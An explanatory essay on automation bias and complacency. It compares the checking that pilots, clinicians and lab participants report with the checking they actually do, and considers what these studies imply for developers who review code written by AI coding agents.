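# Stated and actual monitoring of automation in aviation and medicine, and what it predicts about developers who use coding agents

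## What it means to say one thing about checking and do another

In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, nearly every professional pilot who saw a false engine-fire message on a cockpit display shut the engine down, although the briefing had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

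These pilots were supervising automation that monitored the engines, and part of their job was to notice when it was wrong. Doctors do similar work when software warns them about a prescription, and so do programmers when an AI system writes their code. People in all three jobs sometimes report more checking than they do. An airline, hospital or software firm that relies on those reports (a signature, a survey answer, a click on "approve") may then believe it has a safeguard that it lacks.

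### Basic terms

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. The definition comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the psychologists behind the engine-fire experiments, whose *Automation Bias* describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The bias lies in how someone decides, so the decision can still be right. A pilot who acts on the display without looking further shows the bias even when the display is correct, though nobody notices it then. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), uses the term more loosely, for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and includes a decline in vigilance that is better treated separately.

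Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or catching them late. A researcher has to say how often someone should have looked before calling them complacent, because no pilot can watch every dial at once, and even a supervisor who looks as often as the task warrants will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks.

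Over-reliance on automation leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not announce it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice that other available information contradicts, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes two possible routes to a commission error. People may never look at the other information, or they may see the contradiction and follow the computer anyway.

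A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change to a program, edits the files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished code. Older code-completion tools offered suggestions that the programmer accepted or rejected while writing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents shift the developer's role towards overseeing work that they did not write and may not have followed closely.

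### Stated, observed and effective checking

Stated checking is what a person says, signs or records about how they checked, or about how one ought to check. Observed checking is what an observer, an eye tracker, a screen recording or a log picks up. Effective checking finds an error and leads to its correction. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish almost the same three things for coding agents, and call them perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. They measure perceived oversight by asking people to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5, behavioural oversight by actions such as rereading the requirements or running extra tests, and effective oversight by whether the person fixed the defect.

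In one of their programming tasks, the agent writes a billing function that ignores refunds when it should subtract them. A developer might check it by rerunning the example supplied with the task, or by trying a cancelled charge, which is a sensible test. A log will record either check, but neither will reveal the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund will expose it, because the balance should be zero, but the developer still has to notice that it isn't and fix the code. Another developer might spot the missing subtraction just by reading the function for two minutes, which is an effective check but leaves almost nothing in the log.

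### Five comparisons

The complaint that people "say they check but don't" can rest on any of five comparisons, which are easy to run together.

In the engine-fire questionnaire, pilots stated a rule for what one should do on seeing the message, but they had done something else. Strictly, they didn't misreport anything, because a pilot can believe the rule, break it in the moment and admit to breaking it. People who know a rule also don't reliably follow it. When Skitka told students that they must verify every automated instruction, they did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions than students told only that they could verify them.

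Some pilots made a different kind of statement, about what they had seen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that they "remembered" several further signs of fire that had not been present. The claim concerns one event, so a record of what the simulator displayed can refute it. A sincere report of a confirming cue that never appeared is a phantom memory.

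A third comparison is between how often people say they do something and how often they do it. A developer might say "I read every change before I accept it", and a log might list the changes the developer opened. Medicine has plenty of such figures, though many don't involve automation. In *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy* (2024), patients reported an average adherence of 95.1%, while an objective measure gave 76.0%.

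One can also compare signatures and recorded reasons with what the person did. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses or treatment advice about a patient. Clinicians who overrode a warning about two interacting drugs had to select a reason. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for 121 appropriate overrides, and the patient's chart showed that monitoring in 43 of them (35.5%). Because the entry is a promise to watch the patient, it is only indirect evidence of whether the clinician had checked the software's advice.

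The last comparison is between participants' confidence and the errors they found. Dissanayake and colleagues counted 43 tasks in which participants failed to fix a silent defect, an error that passes the tests supplied with the task. In 34 of them, the participant rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. But confidence is a judgement about the code, and a developer may feel sure because the agent has been right all week, without having checked anything or claimed to have checked.

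People can give a false account of their past checking when they recall it, when they say how often they did it, or when they sign for completed work. Breaking a rule and having misplaced confidence are also failures, but people can fail in either way without misdescribing their own checking.

### How researchers measure each side

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rules people endorse, habits they report, ratings of confidence or thoroughness | What they did on a given occasion |
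| Debriefing | What a person recalls about a particular case | Cues they saw and forgot; the difference between recalling and reconstructing |
| Sign-off or recorded reason | The fact that someone signed or chose an option | Whether any checking went with it |
| Observer | Visible actions and spoken remarks | Silent reading; behaviour when nobody is watching |
| Eye tracker | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Whether the person took in what they looked at |
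| Click log | Files opened, tests run, edits, time spent | Thought, and checks outside the logged software |
| Seeded error (one the experimenter plants) | Whether the person found it | Why they missed it; sound checks aimed at something else |

The usual worry about questionnaires is that respondents make their practice sound better than it is. *Quality of care of Egyptian asthmatic children* (2010), a survey of clinicians, warns that respondents may have given "professionally acceptable" answers instead of describing their actual practice. To test for this, the survey included guideline components that did not exist, and few respondents reported knowing them. Doctors can also underestimate their own practice. *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids* (2007) cites studies in which physicians overestimated their use of guidelines, while *Perceived barriers to guideline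 adherence* (2011), a survey of Dutch general practitioners, cites evidence that doctors' reports agree well with medical records. A researcher therefore can't assume a gap between reported and actual practice and has to demonstrate it in each setting.

The data on actual monitoring also have weaknesses. Slight and colleagues counted monitoring as done if the clinician ordered the right test within a fixed period, which was three days for the drug methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. A methotrexate test ordered on the fourth day would count as a failure, and so, presumably, would a test done at a hospital outside the record system. Some of the missing 64.5% may be late or unrecorded monitoring, although it would take many such cases to close a gap of that size.

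Logged activity is a poor measure of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. They were probably reading or thinking, but keyboard records can't confirm that. Eye tracking was also an unreliable sign of good oversight. Across the whole group, people moved their eyes less on the tasks where they succeeded, but in comparisons between the same person's success and failure, that pattern disappeared on some measures and reversed on another.

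Experimenters like seeded errors because they show most clearly whether a check worked. The result depends heavily on the error chosen, though. Within the same study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A missed error also doesn't show why it was missed. Skitka had to design separate studies, in which the computer's and the gauges' information were equally prominent, to find out whether people who followed bad advice had failed to look or had looked and discounted what they saw.

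Most studies of automation bias recorded only missed errors, not how much people said they had checked. They show that people checked poorly, but they are not evidence that people exaggerate how much they check.

In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty students did a simple simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them about events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18, which is strong evidence that the aid made people less watchful. The students then answered questions about the task's difficulty, their effort, the aid's reliability, and whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility. No question covered how often they had looked at the gauges for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether what they would have said about their checking matched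 what they did.

Both groups reported the same effort, but the effort items asked whether students had tried to track a target better and respond faster on every trial. A student could truthfully agree with all of them and still have waited for the prompts, so the answers don't supply the missing half of the comparison.

### Three explanations of a gap

When someone's account of their checking differs from what they did, the cause could be dishonesty, a wish to please, faulty memory, or a sincere belief that a shallow check was thorough. These causes are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

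People who shade the truth know, at least roughly, that they are doing it, so we would expect their answers to move closer to the record when a survey is anonymous or when they know someone can check a log. Sign-offs seem especially prone to this shading, because people often have to give the convenient answer before they can get on with the job. In the drug-warning study, clinicians had to pick a reason before they could override an alert, and a hurried person may pick one with little thought about whether it is true.

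Faulty memory can lead people to misreport what they saw without intending to. Mosier attributes the pilots' phantom memories to expectation. Experience may lead pilots to see what they expect, and they expect an engine fire to come with several signs. The pilots gave the remembered signs as their reason for shutting the engine down. That could have been an excuse, and a debriefing alone can't rule it out. If Mosier's explanation is right, asking people to be more honest won't help, but a replay of the display might.

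The third explanation describes a problem that is harder to fix with better records. A participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that after running the test cases and the supplied check and seeing both pass, he or she "assumed the solution was correct". There is no reason to doubt this account, and a log could confirm that the tests ran and passed. But the participant overestimated what passing tests can establish, and needs to know which requirements the tests left out.

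The same authors' interviews with 12 regular users of AI suggest that awareness of poor checking varies with the person and the moment. One interviewee skipped checks knowingly: "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good." That person's account matches their behavior, even though the checking is poor. Another said that when busy "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and someone in that state could hardly report it accurately later. These too are recollections, and from a small group, so they show that both things happen but not how often.

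The three explanations also don't cover every case. A clinician may write in a chart that they will monitor a patient, mean it, and forget by the afternoon. The clinician didn't lie, falsely remember a check, or misjudge one, but a chart review would count the entry the same way as a lie.

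## From incident reports to counted checks in the laboratory, 1976 to 2012

Aviation's early records of poor monitoring had the same weakness as that chart review, because they recorded an outcome and an analyst had to guess the state of mind behind it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of incidents from pilots and air traffic controllers, and its staff sort them into categories, which in the 1976 scheme included complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the definition of complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make someone less vigilant and that rests on an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working properly.

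An analyst would probably struggle to apply this to a written report. The report might show that a pilot had missed a warning, but it could hardly show that the pilot had felt satisfied at the time. And once a system has failed, any assumption that it was working looks unjustified.

In 1981, Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, surveyed 100 experienced airline captains, and more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. Their answers were opinions about accidents in general and didn't measure how often they looked at their own instruments. Wiener had doubts about the word, and titled his paper *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* No one produced the effect in an experiment until about a decade later.

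### Trying to produce complacency in the laboratory

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids to warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions, and some people feared that controllers would come to depend on them. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this with 40 university students, who each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and each had a small block of figures beside it that included its altitude. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs.

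The aid missed two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. The experimenters had told these students that it would miss a few and that catching them was an important part of the job, but still expected the aided students to do worse than the unaided ones, especially late in the session. The 20 aided students caught these conflicts 35 times out of a possible 40 (two each), and the unaided students caught them 36 times out of 40. All the misses came in the last half-hour, so everyone caught the early conflict, and five aided students and four unaided ones missed the late one.

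The aided students were slower at the start, taking 28.2 seconds on average to find the first conflict that the aid missed, against 14.1 seconds for students without an aid. For the second, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards the two groups gave similar ratings of their own effort and attentiveness, so in this study what people said about their vigilance agreed with how they performed. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the aided students took their role as backup seriously. That may be so, but with only one late failure of the aid per student, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

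Parasuraman and colleagues gave their 24 participants more to do at once, with three jobs on one screen in a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from the middle of its scale. Normally the automation caught the shift, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a shift, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

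The experimenters varied how consistent the automation was. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and 9 of the 16 for others. For the remaining participants, it switched between those two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. If so, people using automation with constant reliability should stop watching it.

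People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no detectable difference. This surprised the experimenters, since people whose automation missed seven faults in every block had good reason to watch it closely. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

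*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported this result along with a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants. When watching the gauges was the only task, in the second experiment, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The gauges were evidently easy enough to read, and people missed failures in the first experiment because they had other work. This probably explains much of Thackray and Touchstone's negative result too, since their students had a single screen to search and no other task.

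Before the main experiment, the researchers told all participants to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also that the automation was not fully reliable and that they must supervise it. A participant who neglected the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. But the variable group had the same instructions, caught more than twice as many failures, and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. So the constant group could apparently have watched the gauges better without doing much worse at their other tasks.

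Neither experiment recorded how often people looked at the gauges, or asked them how often they thought they had. Parasuraman and colleagues came a little closer to measuring this in a separate study, in which the automation took over one of the three tasks and occasionally behaved oddly, for instance by letting the target drift. When asked afterwards what oddities they had noticed, people reported 50% of them when the automation was tracking, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. Someone might notice a drift and later forget it, so these figures depend on memory as well as monitoring.

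### One failure, and a gauge in plain view

A system that missed two to seven faults every ten minutes would not stay in use in a cockpit for long. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People who were doing several tasks missed the failure more often than people who only had to watch the gauges, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This case matters most for very reliable systems, because a supervisor may see only one serious failure in months of work and has no smaller ones to practise on.

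An aid's initial reliability also seems to matter. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that became less reliable without notice. When the loss was small, people were less likely to report it if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%.

Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested in 1997 whether people miss failures because they are looking elsewhere. They laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone watching the target also had the gauges in front of them. People still missed failures on a gauge they were looking at, evidently because they were not paying attention to it.

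### Whether questionnaires pick out the people who miss failures

If complacency were a lasting attitude, a questionnaire might identify the people most likely to miss something. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman designed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale for this purpose. People use it to rate how far they trust and rely on everyday automation such as cash machines. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh (1993) then tried to relate such differences between people to how well 24 non-pilots did the three flight tasks.

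In the higher-scoring half of the group, people with higher scores on the scale tended to catch fewer failures. The correlation was −.42 (the range is −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship). The link did not hold in the lower-scoring half. With only 12 people in each half, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, will turn up by chance about one time in six. The scale also measures attitudes to automation in general, so even a strong result would have shown that trusting people check less, not whether people describe their own checking accurately.

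Ratings of trust in a particular system predict behaviour little better. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the published correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how often they used it or followed its advice. The average was .15, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The individual results ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a study of six people.

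Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on the same question and also judged the correlation "quite low". They looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that greater reliability raised people's ratings of trust twice as fast as it raised their actual dependence on the automation.

Trust may be more closely related to monitoring, although there isn't much evidence either way. Patton found four correlations between the two, with an average of −.14. The only positive one came from a study in which people had to choose to uncover extra information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and the more trusting people uncovered it more often. The other three averaged −.31, so people who trusted the system more looked at it less. That average gives a study of six people as much weight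 as each of two results from a group of 35. Weighting by the number of participants reduces it to about −.27, and even the larger figure accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people in monitoring. An employer who surveys staff about their trust in a tool will therefore learn little about who is checking it.

### Counting the checks

Researchers can measure checking more directly by hiding the information people need and counting how often they uncover it. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey introduced this measure in 2008, using a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something goes wrong, an alarm comes on and a computer aid proposes a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The operator can order a repair straight away or first click to uncover tank levels, flow readings and graphs to check the diagnosis. Each reading stays visible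 for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but the most complex ones also require the operator to intervene in the system and watch the result.

The researchers could therefore work out which readings a diagnosis required and compare them with those the person had opened between the alarm and the repair order. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that 21% of their participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In a related study from the same year, 75% did. In both studies, most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, so commission errors like these seemed to result mostly from skipped checks.

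*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) complicated that picture. The researchers trained 56 engineering students on the simulation, tested their knowledge of it, and had them work through five 40-minute blocks the next day. Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid for three of the blocks. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of steps to take, and the most automated version carried out the whole repair once the student had approved its diagnosis. The researchers told students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

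Through 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to check them, and that share did not decline significantly from one block to the next. They became less likely to open readings that were useful but not essential. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than like carelessness, and Manzey and colleagues interpret it the same way.

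The students checked less completely when checking was more work. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for those that required them to intervene. In the group whose aid did the repairs itself, most students opened the readings for these complex faults but tended to skip the interventions. Perhaps they had got out of the habit of operating the controls, because their version of the aid never required it after a diagnosis.

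The aid's nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) accepted it. The proportion ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the aid, which was not a significant difference. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so having an aid made students much more likely to get it wrong.

Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it went at their usual pace. They appear to have kept up the routine of checking without thinking much about what was on the screen.

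A student might also have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid. To separate the two possibilities, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated version. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. They asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened to verify it, and how those readings related to one another, then compared the answers with the log of mouse clicks. Few other laboratory studies of the period compared what people said they had checked with a record of what they had checked.

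Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory readings correctly but could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

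The three who misremembered the nitrogen flow did look at it, and a manager who inspected the log would have found nothing wrong with their checking. They remembered the wrong reading, much as some pilots in simulators remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

Manzey and colleagues call this looking without seeing, and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Their direct evidence comes from four students. A student may instead have noticed the low reading, followed the aid, and a moment later misremembered the reading to fit the decision. The timings from the first experiment make this less likely, because someone who had noticed a contradiction would probably pause over it, and those students did not.

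### What a first failure changes

Half the students in the second experiment had already seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis, at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 (4.5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who were seeing the aid fail for the first time. This is called the first-failure effect, in which people are much more likely to miss an automated system's first error than a later one. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students had shown a milder form of it, as they were slow to find the first conflict that their aid missed but not later ones.

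The experimenters had told everyone in the experiment that the aid could be wrong, but the warning evidently became effective only after people had experienced an error. Skitka's students followed about as many wrong instructions whether or not they had to verify them, which also suggests that telling people to check has limited value.

The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before it failed mattered less than the researchers had expected. Among students who had not previously seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. The difference is not statistically significant, but it goes against the idea that people grow steadily more careless with each success, at least over a couple of hours.

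After an early failure, students' trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. The gap lasted to the end, although the trust ratings alone would have suggested that the effect was wearing off.

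Manzey and colleagues recommend considering a few planted failures in every training course, but their students met both failures on the same day. In real work, as the researchers point out, people form habits of relying on automation over months and years, and the effect of a single bad experience in training might not last that long. The planted error and the later one also came from the same aid in the same task, so the study does not show whether one kind of failure prepares people for a different kind.

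### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to this research in 2000. It makes sense to look less often at something that rarely fails, so a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if a researcher has shown that the person looked less often than they should have. Moray and Inagaki called the ideal rate of looking "eutactic", and pointed out that people can also check a reliable system too often.

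The objection applies to the 1993 experiments, which counted missed failures but not how often people looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses that gap by calculating the best way to divide attention in this kind of flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which fits the idea that something was wrong with their checking. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

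The life-support experiments partly answer the objection, because they compare people's checks with a list of the required readings. However, the list contains what a person needs to be certain, and certainty isn't always worth the effort. Full checking was a reasonable standard in the simulation, because a check took a few clicks and the experimenters had asked for it. In ordinary work a check can take much longer.

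Take a programmer who is deciding whether to review a change that a coding agent has made. Let p be the probability that the change contains an error, d the probability that a review will find an error that is there, L the time lost if the error gets through, and c the time the review takes. The average time that a review saves is p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that a review takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and that an error that gets through wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). If 4% of changes contain an error, a review saves 0.04 × 0.6 × 600 = 14.4 minutes on average, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes. If 1% do, it saves only 3.6 minutes, and the programmer would do better to skip it. A review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.8%.

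The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If an error would take up 100 hours, for example because it corrupts customers' records, a review saves 36 minutes on average even at an error rate of 1%. A sensible programmer would therefore skip some reviews and insist on others, and the number of changes they reviewed wouldn't show whether they had chosen well.

The quality of the review matters too. If a tired or distracted programmer finds 30% of errors instead of 60%, a review at the 4% error rate saves 7.2 minutes, which is less time than the review takes. For the students who opened every reading and took in none of them, d was close to zero, and at that level checking wastes time however unreliable the system is. Ordering such people to check more often would waste more time. They need to check differently, or when they can concentrate.

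Rare checking is only justified, though, if the person has a reasonable idea of the error rate, and experience is a poor guide to low rates. Suppose the programmer carefully reviews 20 changes, still finding 60% of the errors, and finds nothing wrong. This will happen about 89% of the time if the error rate is 1%, and about 62% of the time if it is 4%. A clean run of 20 may well feel like good evidence that the agent can be trusted, but it does little to show whether reviewing is worthwhile. Someone who then stops reviewing won't find out whether the error rate has changed, unless the errors show up later in some other way.

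Whether people check enough is a separate question from whether they describe their checking truthfully. A programmer who reviews one change in ten because errors are rare and easy to fix, and who says so, is checking enough and describing it accurately. If errors become harder to fix and the programmer still reviews one in ten, that is too little checking, but the description remains true. A colleague who claims to review every change but reviews nine in ten has given a false account, even if nine in ten is more than the work requires.

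## Pilots who remembered warnings that were never shown, 1992 to 2001

Before the false engine-fire experiments, Kathleen Mosier had studied a similar mistake in crews who used electronic checklists. Airline crews work through a checklist before take-off and in an emergency, traditionally from a paper card. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared paper with two electronic versions in a simulator of a twin-engined airliner at NASA's Ames Research Center. In the manual version, a pilot touched each item on a screen after completing it, and the system confirmed that the item was complete. The automatic version checked about 70% of the items itself, turned the completed ones green and left the rest to the pilot. Twelve crews from one airline took part, four with each kind of checklist.

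The last leg of their trip began with a bird strike just after take-off. An engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds, with no high temperatures or other signs of fire. Both engines lost power, the right one more than the left. The best response was to keep both running, and the mistake was to shut down the left engine, which was the healthier one. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports that three of the four crews with the automatic checklist shut down the left engine, though one of those three crews restarted it straight away. Two of the four crews with the manual version and one of the four with paper also shut it down.

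Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with the automatic checklist and 25% of crews with the paper checklist shut the engine down, but with four crews in each group, that is a difference of only two crews. If the checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews would have shut the engine down anyway, randomly dividing them into two equal groups would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time.

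The crews' conversations are more informative. Crews with the more automatic checklists talked as much as the others but discussed fewer pieces of information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier, Palmer and Degani also took the results to suggest that working through the steps from memory, which involves no automation, discourages crews from gathering information. In both cases a crew can finish the procedure without looking at the engine instruments, so the computer may be only part of the cause.

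A highly experienced pilot sat in the cockpit and rated the crews. Three of the four automatic-checklist crews shut down the wrong engine, but the observer rated this group's handling of the emergency about as highly as that of the paper crews. Over the whole session, crews that talked less got better ratings. With so few crews this could be noise, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on observers, since a quiet and orderly cockpit can look well run while the crew is making a serious mistake.

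### A fire message with nothing to support it

For the experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick recruited pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only the displays and controls that a study needs. Its displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

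At a few points the automation failed without an alert, for instance by not carrying out a change of altitude or heading correctly. Pilots could detect these failures by comparing the displays with the instruction, but they missed 55% of them.

The automation also raised the false engine-fire alarm, but none of the five other indicators from the briefing appeared. Every pilot ("virtually all", according to Aviation Today) shut the engine down. This broke a rule that they endorsed on the questionnaire afterwards. When they explained their decision, 67% recalled at least one supporting sign that the simulator had never displayed.

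### A broken rule and a false memory

Either finding could have occurred without the other. A pilot who believed the message was reason enough could still have misremembered the gauges.

The questionnaire may make the pilots look more inconsistent than they were. They filled it in after the flight, when they had time to think, and the briefing had practically given them the right answer. In the cockpit they also had to weigh two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the fire is real, F the cost of leaving a burning engine running, and S the cost of shutting down a healthy one. Shutting down is the better bet when

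q × F > (1 − q) × S

If F is 50 times S, this holds whenever q is above about 2%, so a pilot whose only evidence is the message should nearly always shut the engine down.

But the pilots could also have checked other displays for signs of fire, which would presumably have taken seconds. If they found none, q would fall sharply, perhaps below the threshold. The danger of a real fire is therefore a better excuse for the shutdown than for failing to check first. Neither the shutdowns nor the questionnaire can show whether the pilots checked.

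The false memories are more troubling for anyone who relies on people's reports. Mosier explains them as a kind of false coherence, in which experienced pilots perceive a consistent picture that isn't there. On this account, modern cockpit instruments are so reliable that a pilot's main job is to notice when one reading doesn't fit the others, and displays designed to be read at a glance make it easy to assume that everything fits.

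Mosier illustrates how convincing a wrong picture can be with the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had entered "−33" while the autopilot was in a different mode, in which that setting means 3,300 feet per minute. The two set-ups look much the same. The contradiction was probably even harder to notice in the false-fire flights, because it consisted of signs that were missing.

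This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the false memories formed. A pilot who expected other signs of fire might have misread a display and shut the engine down partly for that reason. Or the pilot might have acted on the message alone and come up with other reasons only when a researcher asked for them. A third of the pilots shut the engine down and recalled no false sign, so misreading can't explain every shutdown. Every pilot shut the engine down, so the researchers couldn't compare them with pilots who had rejected the message. If such pilots recalled imaginary signs just as often, the false memories would have little to do with the decision.

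Pilots' answers also depend a lot on how researchers word the question. "What other indications did you see?" implies that there were some, and a pilot who wants to be helpful may come up with one. "Describe what was on the display" is less leading. In the 2012 life-support experiment, researchers questioned students at the moment of decision, and a few still misremembered a reading. This makes it less likely that leading questions explain all of the pilots' errors.

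Experiments with airline pilots also tend to be small, because pilots are hard to recruit and simulators are expensive to run. In a sample of 25, a result of 67% is consistent with a true rate from about 47% to 82%. False memories would be common even at 47%, but the 67% figure is only a rough estimate of the rate among pilots.

The simulator could have biased the results in either direction. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which should make them more watchful, but a needless shutdown there has no consequences for them. They also have less reason to make excuses than they would after a real incident, although they may still want to look competent in front of a researcher.

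The false fire happened only once to each pilot, so it shows only that an apparently sincere report of a particular check can be wrong. Neither finding shows whether pilots exaggerate how often they check. If the false fire had happened on a real flight, most of these pilots could have written in good faith to NASA's incident reporting system that other signs had confirmed the fire, and an analyst would have had little reason to doubt them.

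### Students with and without an aid

All the pilots in the 1998 experiment had automation, so we can't tell from the 55% how much they would have missed without it. In the experiment with eighty students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students with an aid missed 41% of unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without one.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. According to Skitka, the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

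The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they believed it was fallible and had gauges they knew to be perfect. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%, so people can evidently rely on a machine even when they underrate it.

The aid did help overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka points out that the aided students' score almost exactly matched the reliability of the aid, which handled 88 of the 100 events properly. The match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply follow the aid. They got about 83 of those 88 events right and dealt correctly with 5.6 of the 12 on which the aid failed, so some of them were checking some of the time.

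Students who agreed more strongly on the questionnaire that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks also made more mistakes. The correlation was .44 with omission errors and .66 with commission errors, far above the average of .15 between people's trust in an automated system and their use of it. Perhaps people describe their reliance on a machine more accurately when asked what it did for them than when asked whether they did their duty. But the result comes from only 39 students, who answered after the task and may have been describing mistakes they had already noticed.

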